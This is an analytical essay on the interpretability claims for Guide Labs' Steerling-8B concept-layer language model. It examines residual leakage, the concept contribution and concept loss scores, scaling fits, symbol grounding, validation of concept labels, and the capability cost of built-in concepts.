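Neither pressure favours the named concepts, since the unknown concepts could absorb the whole residual without them. Only the concept loss and feeding in correct labels are specific to the named concepts. The concept loss trains a model to detect a concept such as football, but not to use it in its predictions. Feeding in correct labels does more, because it pushes the output weights towards relying on the named concepts, but Madsen and colleagues phased it out.

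Dropout applies only during training. In normal use the residual is complete. Guide Labs' documentation for the model's software describes the residual as a small correction and includes it in the sum that goes to the output weights. So unless someone edits a concept, Steerling assigns the same probabilities as it would if its top layer passed h straight to the output. The concept losses still affect those probabilities, because they helped train the layers that compute h.

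A web forum commenter on Guide Labs' release similarly argued that training activations to match labels could make a model appear interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The developers can partly answer this objection. Setting football to zero in the earlier match report while holding the residual fixed lowers the logit for "goal" by exactly 1.8, which is a causal effect in the ordinary sense.

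However, the same answer would work for an arbitrary direction. For any list of numbers r, the hidden state h can be written as r + (h − r). Deleting r while holding the rest fixed changes each logit by exactly the predicted amount, even though r played no part in the model's computation. A decomposition can therefore satisfy agreement perfectly, and nativeness at least formally, just by adding and subtracting r. Whether Steerling's concepts are better than r depends on how much of the prediction they supply and whether their labels are right.

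### The concept contribution score

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with a score they call concept contribution. For a given output token, they take the points that the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual each add to its logit, drop the minus signs, and compute

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

They then average the result over many predictions on text the model hasn't seen. Steerling-8B scores 0.876.

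In the match report, the known concepts added 1.7 points to the logit for "goal", the unknown concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.4. The score counts the known and unknown concepts together, which gives 3.2/3.6, or 0.89, close to the model's average. The known concepts alone supply 1.7/3.6, or 0.47. If the known concepts had supplied nothing and the unknown concepts all 3.2 points, the score would still be 0.89.

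With an average of 0.876, the named concepts' share could therefore be almost anything from zero to 0.876. One of the researchers' experiments shows how much the score can depend on the unknown concepts. In a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the full table of unknown embeddings with the compressed version that Steerling uses. The design of the known concepts stayed the same, but the score fell from about 0.90 to about 0.80 and the residual's share roughly doubled, because the unknown concepts had become less flexible.

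Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of unknown concepts that people can recognise, and a reader may want to count those towards coverage. The score would be more informative with separate figures for concepts named before training, concepts people have identified since, and the rest. The model's weights are public, so outsiders can calculate these shares.

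Another weakness of the score is that contributions with opposite signs don't cancel. Suppose the known concepts add 5 points to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 3.6. The concepts have no net effect on the logit, but the score is 10/13.6, or 0.74. The independence loss should discourage this when the known and unknown contributions vary together across tokens, but it ignores constant amounts, so it wouldn't discourage a steady +5 and −5.

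The softmax also computes each word's probability from the differences between its logit and the others. The next table gives invented contributions for two candidate words.

| Source | "Goal" | "Game" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Residual | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.0 |
| Logit | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The residual is the only reason "goal" is about 7.4 times as likely as "game", yet the concept contribution for "goal" is 0.89. This mismatch could easily occur in practice, since a concept like football makes many words more likely at once, and other parts of the model may determine which of them is predicted. Applying the same formula to the difference between the two most likely words would reveal the problem, and here would give zero.

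Removing the residual altogether is a more direct test. Guide Labs did this with the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is the best evidence so far that the model's predictions don't depend mostly on the residual. It also partly answers the objection about arbitrary directions, because a model would predict badly from arbitrary directions alone.

The result is harder to reconcile with an experiment in the later technical report. Madsen and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model with a residual and one without. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a passage from four options, the model with a residual levelled off at about 0.36 and the one without at about 0.31. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model without a residual had only a little over half the other's advantage over chance. Perhaps a model needs the residual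 to learn well but can do without it later, or perhaps larger models need it less. A model can also become much less accurate at predicting ordinary text and still rank the right ending first on a multiple-choice test.

Removing the residual leaves the unknown concepts in place. A further test could remove those too and measure how well the named concepts alone predict text. A less disruptive test would keep all three parts but replace only the named concepts' activations with those from an unrelated passage. If the predictions barely changed, they would depend little on the named concepts. Sun and colleagues ran a comparable check when they tested whether text matched a chosen concept.

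### Whether a low concept loss means good detection

A model can't depend on "football" in the way the label suggests unless it detects football reasonably well. Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002 for Steerling-8B. This is weak evidence of good detection because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage.

The obvious comparison is a predictor that ignores the text and gives every concept the same probability p, equal to the average share of concepts present. Its loss is

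−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

In the data behind the concept list, 2.93 million chunks had 12.2 million concept assignments, or about 4.2 each. The smaller model that labelled Steerling's training text assigned about 8.3 concepts per chunk in a test on held-out text. With 4.2 labels per chunk, p is 0.00012 and the loss is 0.0012; with 8.3, p is 0.00025 and the loss is 0.0023. Steerling's loss, rounded to 0.002, falls between these. A predictor that used each concept's frequency would have a lower loss than either baseline, still without using the text.

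For comparison, suppose a detector gave 0.9 to each of eight concepts that were present and 0.00001 to every other concept. Its loss would be about 0.000035, nearly 60 times lower than Steerling's.

There are good reasons not to expect a loss that low. Steerling's loss covers only masked tokens, so the model often has to infer the concepts of hidden words. The labels also contain errors and include only the concepts someone found, so the loss penalizes the model for correctly detecting an overlooked concept. Still, we can't conclude from a loss of 0.002 that the detector works.

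Guide Labs' better evidence is an AUC of 96.2% on held-out text. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with a concept gets a higher score than one without it. A predictor that gave everything the same score would get 50%, so Steerling has learned to detect many of its concepts.

Even this leaves room for many false alarms because the concepts are so rare. At 8.3 labels per chunk, the average concept appears in about one chunk in 4,100. If its AUC is 96.2%, then for each chunk labeled with it, about 155 chunks without the label will score higher on average. Some of those may contain the concept, given the gaps in the labels. AUC also doesn't measure how often the top few concepts for a passage are right, which a person reading them would want to know.

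### How the scores change with scale

The developers report that bigger models have fewer ways around a concept layer. In the 2025 post, Ismail and colleagues compared three sizes of model and found that as size increased, concept detection stayed about the same while the concept parts became more independent of each other. They also trained probes to detect the known concepts, once from the concept representation and once from what remained. The probes did better with the concept representation at every size, which suggests that the information was concentrated there, although they don't show whether the model used it.

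Madsen and colleagues later trained a larger range of small models and fitted curves to their scores. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that with more computation, models detected concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly, and based more of each prediction on known and unknown concepts combined. Detection and separation improved mainly with the number of parameters, while the concepts' contribution to predictions increased with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

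Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, so it is a demanding test of the curves. The researchers fitted the curves in two ways, using either total computation alone or model size and the amount of text as separate variables. The second method explained considerably more of the variation among the small models.

| Score | Predicted from computation | Predicted from size and text | Steerling-8B |
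|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |

Steerling's independence loss is about two and a half times the value predicted from model size and training text. Guide Labs describes the loss as better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from computation alone, but that prediction fits the small models less well.

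The two curves also give different predictions for the residual at larger scales. In the fit to computation, concept contribution in diffusion models like Steerling approaches 1, so the residual would eventually contribute almost nothing. In the other fit, concept contribution levels off at about 0.86, which would leave roughly 14% of the average logit outside the concepts however large the model became. Steerling's 0.876 is slightly above that plateau but within its margin of error, and one large model isn't enough to tell which curve is right. Both curves describe known and unknown concepts together, so neither predicts what share the named ones will have.

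The independence loss is hard to interpret as an absolute number. It is based on squared covariances, so doubling every number in both k̂ and û would multiply it by 16 without changing how closely the two are related. It also depends heavily on the model's settings. When Madsen and colleagues switched their small models from the settings used in most of training to those used in deployment, with fewer active concepts and no correct labels fed in, the loss fell to between a third and a tenth of its earlier value.

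Steerling-8B itself went through three stages of training: the main run, a shorter run on better data, and fine-tuning on instructions.

| Score | Main run | Second run | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |

In the last stage, concept contribution reached its highest value while the independence loss nearly doubled. Madsen and colleagues aren't sure why the known and unknown concepts began to overlap more. They suggest that an assistant's reply may involve quite different concepts from the user's message, which would make the concepts harder to predict.

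The combination makes the contribution score hard to interpret. If the known and unknown concepts increasingly pushed logits in opposite directions, both numbers would rise even if the concepts' net effect on the predictions had not grown. The published averages don't rule this out. Signed contributions for each prediction, listed separately for known and unknown concepts, would show whether this happened.

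## Whether concept labels mean what they say

A model could make every prediction through its named concepts and still mislead people if the names were wrong. Nothing obviously ties a list of 4,096 numbers to the word "football", so we need to know what would make a name right before we can judge it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar question, now known as the symbol grounding problem, about the symbols in computer programs.

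### Words that lead only to other words

Harnad's example is a machine that has to learn Chinese as its first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The machine can look up any word, but each definition leads only to more Chinese words. A Chinese speaker understands the same entries, but only because they already connect some of the words with things in the world. Harnad wanted to know how symbols in a machine could have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

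Steerling's concept cards are much like dictionary entries. Someone who has watched a football match will understand the card for football, but they supply the connection between the card and the actual game.

Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, rather than dictionary symbols, but the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the same difficulty remains. If a model has learned only from text, its vectors reflect which words tend to occur together, so they may be related only to one another and not to things in the world. In Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but it has no access to the coconuts and trees they write about.

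Researchers have used "grounding" for several different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What "football" is connected to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Football itself |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements represented in the same system |
| Relational | Other words, such as "goal" and "team" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' shared understanding of which game they mean |
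| Epistemic | Entries about football in a database |

Harnad favoured sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that linking the word "football" to a stored image is not enough, because someone still has to explain what makes it an image of football. Relational grounding only links words to other words. Speakers who agree on which game "football" means are using words that already have meanings, and a database entry is just another representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the problem is about referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but considers the problem unsolved.

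### From text to reference

Their argument that language models can have referential grounding has three premises:

1. A state inside a system refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it.
2. States inside a language model carry information about the world.
3. Training gives some of those states the function of carrying that information.

If all three are true, some states inside a language model refer to things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them.

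Premise 1 requires a function because almost everything carries information about something. A function also makes error possible. On the theory that Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges for the same kind of reason, so if one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

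A model trained on text is connected to the world indirectly, because people wrote the text and what they wrote depended on what they saw and did. This is a reply to the objection to premise 2 that such a model has no contact with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A critic could answer that those people have seen and touched many other things. In a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models differ substantially from people in depending entirely on such indirect links.

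Premise 3 is harder to defend, because predicting the next token is a task about text. But developers usually train chatbots further on people's preferences between answers. If the judges prefer the more accurate answer, this training favours internal states that help the model produce true answers, and truth depends on the world. Those states then have the function of carrying information about the world, even if the model still gets some facts wrong. Grindrod objected in 2024 that models were already impressive without this training, so such a marginal step could hardly be what gives them meaning. The reply is that ability and meaning are separate, since many simple organisms have states with intrinsic meaning and a system with impressive outputs might have none.

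Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough to connect a model's internal states to the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so tracking the situation is often more efficient than memorising descriptions. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on the moves of a board game, developed directions in its hidden states that represented whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When researchers edited the hidden states to flip a piece, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. However, ordinary text rarely determines the state of the world as completely as a game's moves determine the position on the board.

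If an untrained model started by chance with exactly the same weights as a trained one, both would respond identically to every prompt. But because this account emphasizes history, it implies that only the trained model's states would refer to anything. No experiment on the two models could tell them apart, so experiments on a model can't show by themselves that a concept is grounded in this sense.

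### Grounding without correction

A state can refer to something and still be wrong about it. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, leaves open whether language models' states can refer and asks what would correct their errors if they did.

A laboratory might write "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" after a calibrated test, and a different amount of lead would have led to a different number. A language model with no access to the laboratory might write the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of this kind. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but the lead in the sample can't affect what the model writes.

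Training text contains the results of many past corrections, such as measurements that scientists revised before publishing. Reynolds calls the benefit a model inherits from these corrections derivative answerability. Once training ends, new discrepancies can't reach the model this way. Live answerability requires a current route from the facts to the output, such as a sensor, a search or a program the model runs. A model together with its tools and reviewers has corrective control only if live routes let them detect and repair a new error.

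A thermometer with a drift monitor illustrates the five features that corrective control requires. Changes in the thermometer's accuracy must affect the monitor (target access), and the monitor must detect them by comparison with a standard (detectability). That standard must be separate from the thermometer, or both may drift together (independence of the checking route). The alert must be specific enough to guide a repair (attribution), and someone must be able to make the repair in time (effective uptake). If staff ignore every alert, the readings still refer to the temperature, but their errors go uncorrected.

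Reynolds predicts that each route will help mainly with tasks that need it. Access to medical guidelines should improve answers about recommended treatments, but not answers that depend on a patient's current blood pressure. Equal gains on both kinds of answer would count against the distinction. Reynolds has tried the analysis only on simulated data, so the predictions remain untested, but the lead example still shows that reference doesn't guarantee correction.

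### What a text label adds

On Harnad's view, writing "football" beside a variable just adds another symbol. The label helps a reader who knows the word but gives the variable no meaning of its own.

On the account in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, it matters whether a label was used in training or added afterwards. Sparse autoencoder features are labelled after the model has learned them, so the label doesn't change what a feature represents. It is a hypothesis that may be false. Steerling was trained with labels for its known concepts, so those labels helped determine which internal states it developed. But if the small model that assigned the labels regularly labelled rugby reports as football, Steerling would learn to do the same. It would then be debatable whether Steerling's football variable represents football and is often wrong, or represents whatever the small model labels as football,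 but the label would mislead users either way.

Reynolds' distinction also raises a concern about the period after training. Training labels pass on any corrections made to them, but once training ends, nothing automatically revises the match between a concept's name and its variable. A person who can fix wrong cards can check that match during use by comparing the active concepts with a passage, but only for the concepts they have time to examine.

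A modest standard of accuracy is enough for reading a concept layer. The label "football" meets it if the variable activates on passages about football and little else, and makes words about football more likely.

### People naming concepts from their words

A language model generated the concept names in Atlas, and such models can produce convincing names for things that don't belong together. A cluster of tags might share a word but not a meaning, and a check by another model might still miss the problem. Madsen and colleagues therefore had people check a sample.

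For each concept, they took the passages labelled with it and ranked the words by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is how common word w is in passages with concept c, and P(w) is how common it is in all passages. If "goalkeeper" accounts for 0.2% of the words in football passages and 0.001% of words overall, its lift is 200. "The" is about equally common everywhere, so its lift is close to 1. The researchers also filtered out very rare words, because a misspelling that occurred once, in a football passage, would otherwise have an enormous lift.

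Nine annotators saw only the resulting word lists. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. This is stricter than asking people to approve a name, because the annotators had to find the concept themselves and could call a list noisy. The lists covered 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. Of the 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 (a recognisable concept), 27% were 3 (borderline), and 17% were 1 or 2 (incoherent or noisy).

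In the next phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fit the word lists for 34 concepts. They didn't know where each name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
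| A deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

Atlas names received a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for names written by people. In paired comparisons, an Atlas name beat a human one with probability 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66).

This is a good result for Atlas, especially since the people who wrote the human names had worked from the same word lists that the raters used as evidence, while the language model had named clusters of tags. But the 34 concepts in the sample are only 0.1% of the full list. Only ten of them were from science, by far the largest subject in Atlas, so the sample's averages may not match those of the whole list. Raters also gave wrong names with similar meanings an average score of 2.72, so a middling score is weak evidence that a name is right.

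The study also tests the list of concepts rather than Steerling's variables. The characteristic words come from labelled text, and Steerling was not used to produce them. Shuffling the finished model's cards, so that "football" described the variable for medieval law, would therefore change none of the study's results.

### Comparing a label with the words its variable promotes

Shuffling the cards would damage a different score, known concept alignment. To calculate it, Madsen and colleagues multiply a concept's embedding K by the output weights W, which gives the number of points the concept adds to each token's logit per unit of activation. They take the tokens with the highest values:

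top tokens = TopK(W · K)

For football, the top tokens might include "goal", "striker" and "league". A language model then reads the concept's label, its description and the top tokens, and rates the match from 1 (the tokens have nothing to do with the concept) to 5 (they unambiguously represent it). The score is the average rating over a random sample of concepts.

Steerling-8B scores 3.77. This score is more informative than one that training rewards directly, because none of the model's training losses specifies which words a concept should promote.

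The score was close to the 3.87 that Madsen and colleagues had predicted from smaller models. They report that alignment rises towards the maximum of 5 with more computation, but this describes their left-to-right models better than diffusion models like Steerling, for which the fitted curve levels off at 3.92 (uncertainty range about 3.8 to 5). Alignment improved mainly with the amount of training text, so making the model larger may not help much.

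An average of 3.77 could also include many bad labels. If 77% of concepts scored 4 and the rest scored 3, most labels would be decent. The average would be the same if 69% scored 5 and 31% scored 1, but then more than 10,000 concepts would have labels unrelated to their top tokens.

The judge receives the words a concept promotes but not the text that activates it. Steerling uses separate weights for activating a concept and for promoting words, so a variable could activate on recipes, promote football words and still score a 5. The judge also can't detect leakage, because the top tokens are the same whether a variable's activation is 0.90 or 0.91.

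Seeing the label may also make the judge too lenient, since it can look for a connection between almost any label and any list of words. Hiding the label, as in the first phase of the human study, would reduce this problem. So would mixing in similar but wrong labels and checking that they score lower. The judge may be too harsh on concepts like sarcasm, which have few typical words, so an accurate label could still get a low rating.

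Madsen and colleagues argue that the human study supports using a language model in place of human judges, because people found meaning in the word lists and approved the Atlas names. This shows that the task makes sense, but not that a language model performs it as people would. The judge's independence from the labelling model also matters, and Reynolds would measure it by how often the judge repeats that model's mistakes. If the labelling model misnamed 100 concepts and the judge approved 60 of those names, the judge would miss most of the errors, even if it agreed with people about all the correct names.

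Researchers can test a single label more thoroughly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Templeton and colleagues checked a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Because a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would have done the same, the researchers also checked that its strongest activations occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. When they strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

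A similar test of Steerling's football concept could use match reports in varied wording, then reports about rugby and hockey, and then text generated with the concept strengthened. Known concept alignment covers part of the third step. Steerling's detection scores cover the first two, but only to the extent that the Atlas labels are right. These scores are averages over many concepts, so they don't show how many individual concepts would pass every step.

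### Concepts without a human name

All these tests assume that people have a word or phrase for what a variable represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that human vocabulary may not fit a model's concepts, and proposed creating new words for those concepts.

We have good reason to expect some mismatch between concept labels and what a model represents. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a model learns a distinction if it helps to predict the next token, whether or not people make the same distinction. In their post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' representations may be partly or wholly alien, because models learn under such different pressures from people. For example, a model might have one variable for the last item in any list, covering both the final ingredient in a recipe and the final defendant in a court report. It would be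 too broad to label this variable "lists" and wrong to label it "recipes".

A new word would avoid the misleading associations of an old one, but people would have to learn its meaning from examples or by seeing what happens when someone strengthens the variable it names. They could then show that they had learned it by predicting which unfamiliar passages would activate the variable.

The objection also makes the noisy lists in the Atlas study harder to interpret. Some probably came from bad clusters, but others might reflect a real pattern that the annotators had no word for.

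Steerling's unknown concepts partly address the objection, because they can represent distinctions that people don't usually make. The objection also applies less to the known concepts than to features found after training, because the developers chose the names first and trained the variables to match them.

But someone still has to describe each unknown concept, usually in ordinary language. A phrase can describe a concept that has no single word. For example, "you" in six languages describes one of Steerling's unknown concepts well enough. Researchers could test how often such phrases work by giving one group of people a written description of each concept and another group a set of examples, then comparing how well the two groups predict which new passages activate the concept.

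## What built-in concepts cost in capability

Accurate labels on a layer that the model uses would still not be worth having if they made the model much weaker. Researchers long expected that they would. In their survey of interpretable designs, Gao and colleagues trace this expectation to models like linear regression, which people can understand because they add up separate effects, but which are too simple for language. They call the loss of capability from fitting a model's representations to human concepts an alignment tax.

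A narrow bottleneck should also discard information. For example, two match reports might activate the same named concepts even though the next word is "won" in one and "lost" in the other. If only the concepts reach the output, the best possible loss at that word (the negative natural logarithm of the right word's probability) is 0.69 nats, while a model with the full hidden state might get close to zero. Sun and colleagues' review classifiers stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary ones, but choosing among a few classes takes far less information than choosing the next word.

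Steerling-8B avoids most of this problem because its residual carries whatever the concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual partly because they didn't know how the penalty for removing it would grow in a larger model. Their scaling experiment therefore measures how much capability a model loses when concepts are added alongside a residual, which should be less than it would lose if every prediction had to go through concepts.

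### Four families at fixed budgets

Madsen and colleagues compared ordinary left-to-right models, diffusion models like Steerling, and a version of each with the concept module. They trained each family at four compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), and tried four to six model sizes at each budget. A larger model needs more operations per token, so it trains on less text for the same budget. By their formula, 10¹⁹ operations allow about 11 billion tokens for an ordinary model with 86 million parameters, but only about 5 billion for one with 198 million.

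A model that is too small can't make good use of the text, and one that is too large doesn't get enough of it. Loss plotted against the logarithm of model size therefore forms a U shape, and the researchers fitted a parabola to it. The bottom of the parabola gives the best model size and the lowest loss for that budget. They then fitted a power law to the four lowest losses in each family:

lowest loss = a · Cˢ

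Here C is the compute budget, and s is the slope of the line that plots loss against compute on logarithmic axes. If s is −0.060, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.060), or 0.87. Another power law describes how the best model size grows with compute.

A separate fit uses all the runs at once:

loss = L∞ + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The table gives the main results with 90% intervals. Diffusion losses are estimates of an upper bound, so they can be compared only with each other.

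| Family | Slope of loss | Exponent for best model size | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

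The last family has two exponents for model size because an appendix gives 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in a table. Depending on which is correct, adding concepts could have raised the exponent slightly or lowered it substantially. In the left-to-right family, adding concepts raised the exponent from 0.528 to 0.621. With a thousand times more compute, the best ordinary model would therefore be about 38 times bigger, and the best concept model about 73 times bigger.

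### Whether the cost is a fixed offset

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax" in 2025. In a later summary, Madsen and colleagues write that the concept models follow the ordinary ones with "the same slope and a small constant gap".

However, concept models have the steeper fitted slope in both pairs, and the intervals don't overlap. With each tenfold increase in compute, a concept model's loss falls relative to an ordinary model's by about 2% in the left-to-right pair and 4% in the diffusion pair. The technical report instead describes a small, fixed offset in the exponents, but if the exponents differ, the gap in loss has to change with scale.

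Concept models appear to catch up as they get larger, but this is probably because the smallest ones were unusually bad, as Madsen and colleagues say themselves. Every model had the same list of 33,732 named concepts, so the concept module made up most of the smallest models.

| Parameters without the module | Parameters with it | Module's share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 83 million | 89% |
| 87 million | 191 million | 55% |
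| 401 million | 540 million | 26% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 12% |
| 5.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 5% |

At Steerling's size, the concept module holds about 4% of the parameters. This share shrinks as models grow because the module grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the square of that length, multiplied by the number of layers. In a small model, much of the parameter count goes to concepts the model can barely use, which raises its loss and makes the improvement with size look steeper.

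The falling share also depends on keeping the list of concepts fixed, but Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts eventually. Steerling stores two tables for its named concepts, each with 4,096 numbers per concept, so a million would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Compressing the tables, as Guide Labs already does for the unknown concepts, would reduce that number considerably.

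Another weakness is the narrow range of budgets, which covers less than two orders of magnitude rather than the three Madsen and colleagues describe. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, a 17-fold range, and the concept models between 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰, a 31-fold range. The concept models started higher because the module made estimates at the lowest budget unreliable. This difference probably didn't cause the steeper slopes, since loss curves tend to flatten as compute increases, but it leaves fewer budgets at which to compare the families directly. The most useful figure would be the difference in loss at a shared budget such as 3 × 10¹⁹, but the main results table omits it.

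The slope also depends on the method used to estimate diffusion loss. Four methods gave the ordinary diffusion family slopes from −0.071 to −0.039, a wider spread than the change from adding concepts. The comparison between the two diffusion families is fair because both used the same method, but another method might have given a different gap between them.

The experiment gives no sign that the reduction in capability grows over the range tested, but two pairs of models are too few to show that it is constant.

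### Predicting Steerling's loss

Steerling-8B took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train. The formula with a floor, fitted only to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the measured loss was 2.72. A straight line on logarithmic axes predicted 2.25, about four times as far off.

Steerling's loss was 0.11 nats higher than predicted, which is a fairly small error for such a long extrapolation. On a geometric average, it gave the correct token a probability about 10% lower than predicted. But this tests whether a concept model's loss is predictable, not how much lower the loss would be without concepts.

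We can't answer that second question from the fitted curves. The floor for ordinary diffusion models is 2.66, which is above the 2.61 predicted for Steerling. Taken literally, the two curves imply that Steerling should beat every ordinary diffusion model trained on this text, however large. The wide intervals around the floors better reflect how uncertain it is to extrapolate from the small models. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text would measure the effect on capability directly, but Madsen and colleagues compare it with other developers' models instead.

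### Benchmark scores

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which Madsen and colleagues say used 2 to 16 times more compute, averaged 57.8%. The claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers is based on these averages, though the relative gap is closer to 11%. When Guide Labs released the model, it emphasised that Steerling beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B on average, but the newer peers are well ahead of Steerling.

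| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (passage endings) | 70.3 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 64.2 | 72.5 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 75.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 73.6 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.4 | 45.9 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52.3 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 45.9 | 79.8 |
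| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 44.4 | 13.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 8.0 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 31.4 | 19.1 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 67.3 |

LLaDA is probably the most useful comparison because it is also a diffusion model. Steerling matches or beats it on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, but is almost 20 points behind on MMLU and solves about a quarter as many MATH problems.

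Some of that gap comes from training mistakes unrelated to concepts. Only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the main training run were mathematics or code. The run also masked more of the text over time, and the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak during the period of heavy masking. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code and more evenly spread masking, raised MMLU from about 30% to 46% and GSM8K from 14% to 44%. The benchmark scores therefore can't separate the effects of concepts from those of data, compute and training mistakes.

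Steerling fell further behind after instruction tuning. It averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, while five tuned peers averaged 45.4% and Llama 3 8B reached 55.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Steerling scored 17.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 41.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Steerling scored 29.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, though the peers did little better.

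Steerling is also weak at code, which the comparison with peers omits. The base model solved 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval and 11.0% in MBPP, a similar test. The strongest models of late 2026 can often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even the best peers in the table are far below that level, so the claim that built-in concepts would reduce a frontier model's capability only slightly is still an extrapolation.

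### The cost of the labels

The operation counts in the scaling experiment include running the concept module but not labelling the training text. A 24-billion-parameter model tagged the Atlas sample, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model labelled the full 1.5 trillion tokens.

Running a model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. By that estimate, the small model needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations to label everything, or roughly 2% of the compute used to train Steerling. The main training run used 320 A100 processors for 21 days, or about 161,000 processor-hours, so the labelling might have taken a few thousand more at the same efficiency.

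Better labels would take much more compute. Judges rated the small model's labels lower than the original ones, but having the 24-billion-parameter model read the whole corpus would take about 7.2 × 10²² operations, nearly as many as training Steerling, not counting the operations needed to write the tags. Revising the concept list later would also take a lot of compute. Guide Labs saved an embedding of every chunk, so labeling old text for a new concept should take relatively little, but the language model would still need more training to learn it.

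### Making most weights zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a much stricter kind of structure. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can follow them individually. The method doesn't assign concepts in advance, so people still have to work out what each part does.

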